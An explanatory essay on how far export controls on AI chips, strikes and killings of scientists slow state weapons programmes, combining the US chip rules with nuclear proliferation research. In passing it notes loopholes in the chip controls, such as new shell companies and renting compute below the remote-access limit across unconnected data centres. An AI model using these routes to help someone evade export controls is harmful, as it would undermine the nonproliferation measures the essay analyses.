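# How far restricting AI hardware and expertise can slow a state's weapons programme

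## What a weapons programme needs, and where AI enters it

A weapons programme is a state's organised effort to develop and produce a weapon, whether nuclear or conventional. States that fear a rival's programme can slow it without invading by refusing to sell the rival equipment and knowledge, bombing the sites where the work goes on, or killing the leaders and scientists behind it. How much time such measures gain is an old question about nuclear weapons, and governments now face it with artificial intelligence (AI) too.

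The United States withholds its best AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's A100 that are built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, from China. The US Commerce Department defended its latest restrictions partly by arguing that advanced AI could help a hostile state develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The United States and Israel have used force against Iran, bombing its nuclear sites and attacking its leaders. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thinks Iran had made more than 400 kilograms of near weapons-grade uranium before the strikes of June 2025, and still does not know what became of it (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

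Scholars disagree about what sets the pace of weapons programmes. The security account is that outside threats determine whether and how hard a state pursues a weapon, so pressure may speed the work up. The capacity account is that industry, materials and skill determine whether and how fast a state gets one, so withholding them should slow the work down.

### The inputs

Every weapons programme starts with a political decision, which leaders have to keep renewing as costs mount. It then needs money, materials, equipment, skilled people and time. A nuclear programme is the clearest example because its stages are few and well known. The state obtains uranium, then either enriches it or uses it to fuel a reactor and separates plutonium from the spent fuel. It also designs and builds a device, and finds a missile or an aircraft that can carry it. Making the material has usually been the most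 expensive stage. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went into the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only a small part went into the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Outsiders can reach some of these inputs more easily than others. A plant stays in one place and takes years to build, whereas a state can move finished material because it is compact. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) cited experts who thought that Iran's key sites had been badly damaged but that the country might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. That uranium is enriched to 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of it is the isotope U-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, but weapons use about 90 per cent, so the stock would need further processing.

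People are harder to classify. They carry tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing the work that nobody can fully write down, so a programme that loses its specialists cannot replace them with its files alone. The US government evidently values this input. The National reported that it offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, including the whereabouts of scientists. The political decision is the only input that no exporter can withhold.

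A programme for weapons that use AI needs the same things, with chips as the scarce equipment and trained models as something like the material. But a trained model can run on any number of machines, whereas a kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb.

### Four uses of AI, and the compute each one takes

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, or to run simulations. Weapons work can require anything from one small chip to tens of thousands of large ones, and the effect of a ban varies with the amount. A laboratory that needs eight chips can find a middleman, but a company that needs 25,000 must also find a building and a power supply, and the seller will notice the size of the order. The chip counts below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

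Weapons laboratories use computers to calculate how a device will behave, so that they can test less or not at all. They can also train AI models on the results to approximate these calculations quickly. The amount of compute needed depends on what the state is trying to do. American designers produced the first bombs in 1945 with desk calculators and punched-card machines, which had far less computing power than a few modern processors, so a shortage of AI chips is unlikely to hold up a state that wants a first, crude weapon. Maintaining an advanced arsenal without test explosions takes much more computing power. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that serves the US stockpile, contains more than 40,000 processors.

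Physics simulations also generally need 64-bit numbers, while AI models can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and 64-bit performance every 2.05 to 3.79 years. A weapons laboratory limited to old chips should therefore fall behind more slowly than an AI company in the same position.

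Armed forces also take general models from civilian firms and use them for analysis, planning and cyber work. Since the firms have already paid for the training, the military needs only enough compute to run the model and perhaps to adapt it. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes, so one machine can hold a copy. Serving a large headquarters, or retraining the model on the military's own data, would take more chips, probably hundreds.

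Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, lists fusing sensor feeds, running language models and supporting decisions among the tasks for which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, needs advanced compute. A ban can limit this kind of use by keeping chips from the military itself or from the civilian company whose model the military would later adopt.

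A drone that recognises its target, or a missile that finds its way after jamming has cut the radio link, carries its own embedded chips. Each weapon needs only one or a few, and they must be light, cheap and low-power. Data-centre chips are unsuitable because they use too much power; a single Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts. Training the software usually takes between one and a few dozen chips, since a network that spots vehicles in a video feed is much smaller than a language model. Bresnick, who favours stricter controls, concedes that several applications, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. Tighter rules would therefore not threaten all of China's military AI.

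Training frontier models, the most capable of their day, is at the other extreme. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal to raise that threshold to 10²⁶, and notes that training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 25,000 of these chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in roughly four months, while 750 would take more than ten years.

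Good engineering reduces the amount of hardware needed. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit DeepSeek's optimisation techniques with making up for the slow connections, but this still took thousands of chips working as one cluster. Ansari lists three properties that make compute practical to regulate, which are that it is detectable, that governments can exclude buyers from it, and that they can count it. Power use helps to explain why detectability is on the list, since 25,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 17.5 megawatts before any cooling.

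Washington seems to have been targeting frontier training when it first restricted AI chips in 2022. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, for the view that "the real cause" was a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. But a frontier model helps a weapons builder only if it arrives in a usable form, such as an analyst's assistant or help with research and code. A ban on training chips therefore affects weapons indirectly and with a delay, because models trained before the ban continue to work.

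### What counts as delay

A measure delays a programme if the state gets a usable weapon later than it otherwise would have. It stops a programme if the state never gets one, because its leaders give up or cannot go on. A measure can also raise the programme's cost or lower the weapon's quality without causing a delay. For example, a buyer might pay a smuggler double for the same chip and get it on time, or engineers might make do with a weaker chip and finish the weapon on schedule but with poorer aim.

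Losing an input delays a weapon only if the rest of the work has to wait for it. Suppose the material for a bomb will take five years and the missile seven, and the two projects run side by side. The weapon is ready in year seven. An attack that sets the material back by two years causes no delay, and one that sets it back by three causes a delay of one year. The finishing date is that of the slowest project, max(t₁, t₂, …), and a setback to any other project delays the weapon only if it exceeds that project's slack. The time it takes to rebuild a bombed plant therefore usually overstates the delay.

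The calculation also assumes that an attack does not change the leaders' commitment to the programme. If they respond with more money and people, the delay shrinks, and in principle the weapon could arrive sooner than it would have without the attack, as the security account warns. If they become discouraged, the delay grows. Every figure for delay is an estimate, because nobody can observe when the weapon would otherwise have arrived.

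The definition of delay needs some adjusting for AI. Drones and command systems already exist and AI improves them gradually, so there is often no single date to push back. Delay then has to mean that a state reaches a given level of performance later than it otherwise would have. If a ban forces a military to field a worse model this year, the military has lost quality, and if it gets the better model two years late, the ban has also delayed it by two years.

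Bresnick claims only that chip controls cause delay, calling them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". Del Sozzo and colleagues are more sceptical. They grant that controls make compute harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but they see little current or historical evidence that the resulting performance gap lasts for long. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a gap that closes in a few years is still a delay of a few years. Both leave open how long the delay would be and whether a lack of chips was holding up the military use in question.

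### How US chip controls work

An export control is a legal ban or licence requirement on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the US system, introduced its first controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the strategy as keeping China from getting advanced AI chips, keeping it from obtaining or making alternatives, and letting US firms continue to sell it less advanced products. The October 2023 revision consisted of separate rules for chips, chipmaking equipment and named buyers (National Law Review, 2023).

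For chips the main test is a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip can work at several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800.

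The 2022 rule covered a chip if its TPP reached 4,800 and its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Because both conditions had to hold, Nvidia could design around the rule. It sold China the A800 and the H800, which had essentially the same silicon but slower connections, until BIS banned those too in 2023. The January 2025 version, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it, has no test for connection speed. Its strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if it also has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. The density test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could wire together in quantity. A second category covers chips somewhat below those thresholds.

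No chip that scores under 1,600 meets any of these processing tests. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module sold for robots and drones, scores about 1,100. The performance thresholds therefore exclude much of the hardware that guides a weapon in flight, and only other rules, such as those on military buyers, can restrict it.

Exporters can still sell a chip above the threshold if BIS grants a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial to the H200 and its equivalents going to China until January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent American laboratory has to test the goods, and the recipient has to screen whoever uses the chips remotely. Del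 Sozzo and colleagues found that this change cuts the gap between the best Nvidia chip on the US market and the best one Nvidia may export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That comparison is per chip, and the number of chips that arrive matters at least as much for training, though it hardly matters to a laboratory that wants only a dozen.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is or what the goods are for. The Entity List names organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, need a licence to ship to these entities. The restriction also covers goods made abroad with US technology. The list's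 obvious weakness is that it does not include newly created shell companies. The control that bears most directly on weapons simulation is in the 2022 rules, which required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers, whoever owned them, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls*.

Controls on chipmaking equipment target China's ability to make its own chips. They constrain it most in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government blocks their export to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judged that this should in principle rule out Chinese production at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, the newest generations of chip manufacturing. An equipment ban takes years to have its full effect, as factories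 elsewhere move on to generations that China cannot reach, whereas a chip ban takes effect at the next delivery.

These controls still left Chinese companies free to rent chips over the network, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. Ansari observes that chip controls alone cannot prevent such access, check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, or stop anyone from pooling weaker chips. BIS addressed remote access in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees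 a high risk of diversion.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer just under the limit could run and adapt general models for a large organisation, but could not train a frontier model in a useful time. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads. A customer who only wants to run many separate copies of a finished model might therefore rent from several unconnected centres and stay under the limit at each.

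## The case that threats drive weapons programmes

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) gives the standard statement of what he called the security model, although he wrote the article to show that the model was inadequate. He thought that most American policymakers and international relations scholars took it for granted. In this model, states have to protect themselves because no higher authority will. When a rival gets nuclear weapons, a strong state builds its own, while a weak state relies on a nuclear-armed ally's promise to retaliate. The weak state can never be sure of that promise, because an ally that kept it might lose its own cities.

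On this view, nuclear weapons spread because each new arsenal threatens another state, which then builds its own. During the Second World War the main belligerents all feared that an enemy would get the bomb first. After Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, Stalin reportedly told his scientists to supply one "in the shortest possible time". Britain and France built theirs because they feared the Soviet Union and doubted that the United States would risk its own destruction to defend them. China had faced American nuclear threats at the end of the Korean War and again over Taiwan in the 1950s, and had found the Soviet Union a hesitant ally. It tested a bomb in 1964. India, which had fought China in 1962, tested in 1974, and Pakistan then hurried to match India.

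The threat is a better explanation of which states entered this race than of why the United States won it. According to Sagan, the Americans wanted the bomb no more than the other powers did, and finished first because they invested more and made the right technical choices.

Supporters of the model explain restraint the same way. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s, and President F.W. de Klerk later told parliament that it had done so because of Soviet expansion in the region and the Cuban troops in Angola. His government destroyed the bombs in 1991, after a ceasefire in Angola and the end of the Cold War had removed the danger.

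If threats drive weapons programmes, outsiders can slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new states but cannot end it. Security guarantees to allies should work best because they remove the reason for wanting a bomb, whereas withholding equipment leaves that reason in place. An attack may strengthen that reason, but fear can speed up the work only if the state was not already going as fast as it could.

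### Who wants the bomb and who can get it

If each state that built the bomb had prompted its rivals to do the same, there should be more nuclear-armed states than today's nine. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) account for the shortfall by separating a state's willingness to build the bomb from its opportunity to do so. Debs and Monteiro (2017) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that states acquire nuclear weapons only when they have both.

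A state must face a grave threat before it is willing to build nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro open the manuscript of their book by quoting a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

The threatened state must also lack an ally that it trusts to protect it. South Korea came close to this position in the 1970s. Farago (2025) recounts in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear programme after the United States had withdrawn an army division and begun to improve relations with China. Washington got him to stop by threatening to abandon South Korea altogether. The pressure worked because it came from his protector, and he had more to lose from a break with the United States than he could gain from a bomb. Threats from an enemy do not give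 a state this reason to stop its programme.

Opportunity means being able to finish the job. A bomb takes years to build, and an enemy who notices the work may launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For Monteiro, opportunity therefore requires high power relative to the state's adversaries. In simplified form, the adversary gains from attacking if

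q × L > C

where L is what it would lose if the state got the bomb, q is the chance that an attack would prevent this, and C is the cost of the war. A strong state makes C large. North Korea is poor, but its artillery can reach Seoul, which has much the same effect. Hiding or dispersing the programme makes q smaller.

According to the publisher's summary of Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics*, states that face no threat or have a reliable protector do not want the bomb, and weak states without a protector cannot get it. A weak state has its best chance of getting the bomb when it has a partly reliable ally, whose support might deter an attack without making the state feel safe. An early outline by Debs and Monteiro put seven countries in a chapter on loose alliances: Sweden, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Taiwan and Pakistan. All but Sweden and Taiwan went on to build a bomb.

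The idea that force backfires gets less support from this version of the security account than from the simple chain reaction. Bombing a state makes its leaders more willing to build a weapon, but also shows them that they may be prevented from building one. Which effect is larger depends on whether the attacker can strike again and seems prepared to. The argument also involves a kind of capacity, since a state must be strong enough to survive until the weapon is ready.

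### Testing the link between threats and programmes

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested explanations of this kind statistically, using data on the world's states from 1945 to 2000. They divided the path to the bomb into exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one, and estimated what makes a state enter each stage. One of their tools was the hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a state which has not yet entered a stage will enter it now, and a common form of the model is

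h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline and the x's are facts about the state, such as whether it has a long-standing rival, how many military disputes it has had recently and whether a great power has promised to defend it. The b's measure how much each fact matters. If b for rivalry were 0.7, a state with a rival would be about twice as likely to enter the stage as an otherwise similar state without one, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

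Singh and Way found that a threatening environment was associated with a higher risk of proliferation, and a great power's security guarantee with a lower risk. Drawing on their study and a later one, Ariel Petrovics says in *The Right Tool for the Job* that states facing military threats are more likely to start a programme and to carry it through to a test. In their introduction to a collection of later statistical studies, Gartzke and Kroenig also report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build an independent arsenal.

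The security account predicts this pattern, but some of the disputes may result from the programme itself, because a state that secretly works on a bomb alarms its neighbours. The number of cases is also small, and much of the field has used the same ones. Most contributors to Gartzke and Kroenig's collection used or refined a standard set of measures that includes Singh and Way's. PNNL, a US government laboratory, checked its forecasts against Singh and Way's classification of states, which it treated as correct. Agreement between such studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

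### Whether pressure reverses a programme

Petrovics asked which foreign policies made states that already had a weapons programme cut it back, using data from 1945 to 2012. She counted a programme as growing in any year when the state opened or enlarged plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and as rolling back when it closed or shrank them. She related these changes to ten policies the state had faced the year before, including threats, sanctions, foreign aid and nuclear cooperation agreements, under which a supplier helps with civilian nuclear power and often gets inspections in return.

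The table converts some of her estimates into odds. A figure of 2 means that the policy doubled the odds of that outcome relative to no change, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Policy the state faced | Odds that the programme grew | Odds that it rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Military force | 1.9* | 2.8* |
| Threat of force | 2.2 | 1.3 |
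| Nuclear sanctions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 1.2 | 1.8* |
| Reduced diplomatic ties | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Petrovics concludes that coercion carries the greatest risk of backfiring and that lasting cooperation works better. Her estimates support the claim about cooperation more firmly than the claim about coercion. States that faced force were more likely to expand their programmes, but force was linked even more strongly to roll-back. Sanctions had no clear effect in either direction. In the raw figures, programmes grew in 23 per cent of the years after a threat and 14 per cent of other years, but the 23 per cent represents only six of 26 cases.

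An earlier model, in Petrovics's 2018 slides *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, gave a different result for force, with odds of 3.4 for growth and 2.7 for roll-back. Whether force does more harm than good thus depends on how one sets up the analysis. Her measure of force is also very broad. It covers 706 of the 954 country-years in the raw comparison, and most of those almost certainly did not involve raids on nuclear plants.

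She advises governments to reduce "demand, not capability". A policy can change what a state is able to build, what it gains or loses by building, and how threatened it feels. Bombing reduces the ability to build but makes the state feel more threatened. A nuclear cooperation agreement gives the state more technical skill, but also makes it feel less threatened by signalling friendly intentions. Petrovics found that such agreements were associated with more roll-back of weapons programmes, not the growth we would expect if skill and equipment were what mattered. In the slides, the largest effect came from agreements with rivals, whose friendliness should be the most reassuring.

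This is good evidence that motives matter, but it does not show that denial fails. Suppliers probably prefer to sign agreements with governments that are already losing interest in a bomb, and looking at the following year's change does not correct for that. Gartzke and Kroenig, however, cite work by Brown and Kaplow in which technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency made proliferation more likely. Petrovics acknowledges that the figures for force count a bombed plant as roll-back even if the leaders are now more determined than before. And since she measures whether plants open or close, a sanction that delayed a plant by five years could appear to have no effect.

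### Politics at home

Sagan objected that scholars too often see a state build a bomb and then work backwards to a threat they assume caused it. He proposed two other models. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote a bomb because it brings them money, prestige or votes, and they exaggerate foreign threats to get the bomb built. In the norms model, leaders build or renounce the bomb because of what they think a modern, respectable state does.

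India is his best case for domestic politics. If China's test in 1964 had been decisive, India should have rushed to build a bomb or sought a firm guarantee from a nuclear power. It did neither consistently, even though US intelligence thought India could test a bomb by 1967 or 1968. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a few advisers and scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how the weapon would fit their plans, and the defence minister heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion. Gandhi was deeply unpopular at the time and faced a recession and a railway strike. Her support rose by a third in the month after the test.

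Farago, who defends the security model, points out that Indira Gandhi's predecessors had worried about China. Jawaharlal Nehru publicly opposed nuclear weapons but let the chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, research every aspect of nuclear power in case India needed them. After the Chinese test, Lal Bahadur Shastri asked the superpowers for guarantees and told Bhabha to shorten the time India would need to build a bomb. Indian analysts cited by Farago believe that the failure to get those guarantees, and American pressure during the 1971 war with Pakistan, persuaded Gandhi to go ahead.

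The two histories fit together fairly well. Fear of China kept India's nuclear option open, and domestic politics seems to have decided when India tested. On the American estimates, India tested six or seven years later than it could have, and much of that delay came from arguments in New Delhi.

The South African evidence fits the security account less well. Sagan notes that research on nuclear explosives began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and that the prime minister approved building devices in 1974, a year before Cuban forces intervened in Angola. The first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. Farago replies that once the threat had appeared, the military took over the programme and redesigned the bomb. This explains why the programme became a military one but not why it began.

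Etel Solingen, a political scientist whose work Sagan and Farago's other opponents draw on, explains nuclear decisions by looking at the groups that keep a government in power. Banks, exporters and others who depend on foreign markets tend to oppose a bomb because they would lose those markets. Leaders who rely on groups that want to close the country off are more inclined to consider one. Her explanation fits Argentina, which lost the Falklands War to a nuclear power in 1982. On the security model, that defeat should have made it want a bomb more than ever. Instead, new civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil, supported by groups that wanted access to world markets, gave up their programmes. Farago answers that defeat brought down the Argentine junta and that democracy then eased relations with Britain and others. But on that account the government changed before the threat did, which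 largely supports Solingen's explanation.

### Prestige and personality

France is the main example of the norms model. Sagan thinks that French leaders wanted the bomb mainly as proof that France was still a great power. He shows that the government started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, a common explanation of the French bomb, in which American pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. Seven other European states, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, could have built a bomb and faced a Soviet threat at least as great as the one France faced, but none of them built one.

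He argues that Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil because having a new arsenal was no longer respectable. Ukraine had more than 4,000 of these weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and the last of them left in 1996. By then, in his account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, had made new nuclear states look like outcasts. Farago stresses instead that Kyiv insisted on written security assurances, which it received in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine may discourage other states from accepting such assurances, but it doesn't show why Ukraine accepted them.

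Iran is Farago's strongest case against the norms model. Ayatollah Khomeini, the supreme leader from 1979, considered nuclear weapons contrary to Islam and froze the reactor contracts he inherited from the Shah. Iraq invaded in 1980, with support from much of the world, and later used chemical weapons against Iranian troops with few diplomatic consequences. In 1984 Iran resumed its nuclear work. Within a few years it had bought centrifuge designs and 400 centrifuges from A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold enrichment technology abroad. Khomeini was in charge throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the change of policy. Threat does not fully explain Iran's interest in nuclear weapons, however. Three months after the revolution, and more than a year before the war, another senior cleric, Mohammad Beheshti, was telling his aides that Iran needed them.

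In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans argues that leaders' psychology is decisive in whether a state seeks nuclear weapons. In his view, the consequences of going nuclear are too uncertain for leaders to decide by weighing costs and benefits. The leaders who want a bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see foreigners as hostile and their own nation as at least their equal. Fear and pride together make them feel that they absolutely need the bomb.

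Hymans tried to measure this by analysing the major foreign policy speeches of Australian prime ministers over 30 years. He scored each leader on solidarity with important foreign countries or groups and on the status they claimed for Australia. Two prime ministers scored close to the oppositional nationalist type, with low solidarity and high status. One of them, John Gorton, was the only prime minister in the study who tried to get a bomb. The other, William McMahon, tried to stop him. Hymans calls Gorton's score a striking success for the method, but concedes that speeches are only one indicator and not always the best. Since the method fits Gorton but not McMahon, it is hard to conclude more than that personality may matter.

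### Whether any evidence could count against the account

More broadly, Hymans argues that believers in the security account have predicted far too many nuclear states. By 2006 only about a fifth of the states that could have built a bomb had done so. In the 1960s, people expected dozens of nuclear powers that never appeared. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* gives most of the credit for this to the political climate that the United States created.

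Debs and Monteiro can reply that the states which abstained mostly faced no grave threat, had a protector, or were too weak to complete a programme. This improves on the chain-reaction account, but it depends on which protectors count as "reliable". The same American alliance was enough for West Germany but not for France. Hymans argues that on realist logic no guarantee should ever be enough, since an ally may later become an enemy. The explanation is circular if an ally is judged reliable because the state it protected did not build a bomb.

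"Security" can also be defined very broadly, as Farago does. In Iran, he takes it to mean deterring a foreign enemy. In North Korea, he says, the danger of the early 1990s was economic collapse, so Kim Jong-il was also seeking security when he agreed in 1994 to freeze his programme in return for sanctions relief and other help. Sagan had suggested that de Klerk destroyed South Africa's bombs partly to keep them from the African National Congress, which was about to take power, and Farago calls that a security motive too. Each reading is plausible by itself. But if security can explain building a bomb, freezing a programme and destroying an arsenal, it is hard to think of a decision it could not explain.

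Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, guard against identifying threats after the fact by setting out how they classify each case. They search the historical literature for the states that a potential proliferator itself considered direct threats, and they infer from a nuclear power's behaviour which side it would take in a war. However, a government that wants a bomb has every reason to exaggerate the threats it faces. Counts of disputes and treaties, such as those Singh and Way used, are harder to manipulate but cruder, because the existence of a treaty is weak evidence that anyone believes in it.

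The claim that threats drive weapons programmes can be tested if its defenders define threat and protection before they look at the outcome. A state that built a nuclear bomb without a serious foreign enemy would count against it, and South Africa's first steps come close. Sagan accepts that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan, but disputes that it explains them all. The threats a state faces are therefore a good starting point for predicting how it will respond to pressure, though they are a poor guide to timing.

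### If the leader is killed

The disagreement matters in practice when a foreign power kills a leader. If outside threats drive weapons programmes, it hardly matters who takes over. The successor faces the same enemies, who have just shown how dangerous they are, and should want the weapon at least as much. If Hymans is right, the wish for a bomb may end with the leader's death, but a successor may also want one even if the dead leader did not. On Solingen's theory, the result depends on which coalition wins the succession, and a foreign attack seems more likely to help the coalition that wants fewer ties to the outside world.

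India offers a rough test, because two heads of its Atomic Energy Commission died within six years. Bhabha, who had lobbied loudly for a bomb, died in an air crash in January 1966. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and, according to Sagan, ordered a halt to preparations for a test. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who favoured a bomb began to lobby Gandhi, and India tested less than three years after his death. The changes in leadership seem to have first delayed and then advanced the programme by years, while the main threat stayed much the same because China had nuclear weapons throughout.

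Neither death gave India a new reason to fear an enemy, whereas an assassination would have. Khomeini's early resistance to nuclear weapons suggests a further risk, that an attacker may remove the leader who was holding the programme back. This risk bears on Iran's new leadership.

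## The case that capacity limits weapons programmes

Most governments that have tried to build a nuclear weapon since the mid-1950s have failed. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists 17 countries that pursued one from 1954 onwards by taking important steps such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment with no other use. China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa succeeded. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan did not, and Iran had not when Miller wrote.

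All 17 wanted the bomb enough to start work on it, so having a motive cannot by itself explain which of them got it. On the capacity account, the difference lay in their means. It helps to split a state's chance of getting a weapon in two:

P(weapon) = P(start) × P(finish, once started)

Threats mainly explain whether a state starts a weapons programme. Capacity should matter most for whether the state finishes it, but it can also affect the decision to start, because leaders who doubt that they can finish a bomb have less reason to begin one.

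The list of failures makes the capacity account look slightly stronger than it is. South Korea and Taiwan gave up in the late 1970s under American pressure, and scholars still argue about whether Argentina ever intended to build a weapon. Some of the ten might have succeeded if they had continued.

### Measuring the means

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used data on states from 1939 to 1992 to try to separate means ("opportunity") from motives ("willingness"). Debs and Monteiro use "opportunity" more broadly, to include surviving a rival's attack.

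Jo and Gartzke measured each state's technical means by giving it one point for each of seven assets: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists or engineers, specialists in electronics or explosives, the capacity to make nitric acid, and the capacity to generate enough electricity.

Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that technical capability and security concerns both made a state more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. Security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped to explain which states acquired nuclear weapons. Signatories of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme. These results support the view that capacity limits weapons programmes, but they suggest that threats matter too.

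The index is a better measure of how easily a country could start a nuclear weapons programme than of how close it is to a bomb. Ordinary industry uses nitric acid and employs chemical engineers, and a state could score seven without owning an enrichment plant.

Miller used a cruder measure, devised by Singh and Way, that classes a country as industrial or not by its steel production and its production and use of electricity. In his model, industrial countries had 7.24 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. Odds and chances are nearly the same for an event this rare, so if a country without much industry had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting in some year, an otherwise similar industrial country would have a chance of about 0.7 per cent.

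That effect is large, but the industrial country is still very unlikely to start a programme. Canada, Japan and West Germany all had the industry and, by Miller's definition, never pursued a weapon. So capacity looks more like a condition for having a programme than a cause of one.

### What outside help adds

If a lack of means holds states back, foreign help should make them more likely to succeed. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig examined the most dangerous kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that states that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. A supplier's engineers can spare the recipient years of trial and error and pass on tacit knowledge by working alongside its staff. France, for instance, secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing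 plant from the late 1950s.

Libya is a counterexample to the link Kroenig finds between assistance and success. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from A.Q. Khan's network, and it also received a bomb design. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Libya had mostly received goods, whereas France and Israel had worked together on a plant. Suppliers may also choose partners that look able to use the help, in which case some of the success linked to assistance would have come without it.

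Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This combines the two accounts, since a threat gives a state reason to use the skills it gained through an agreement.

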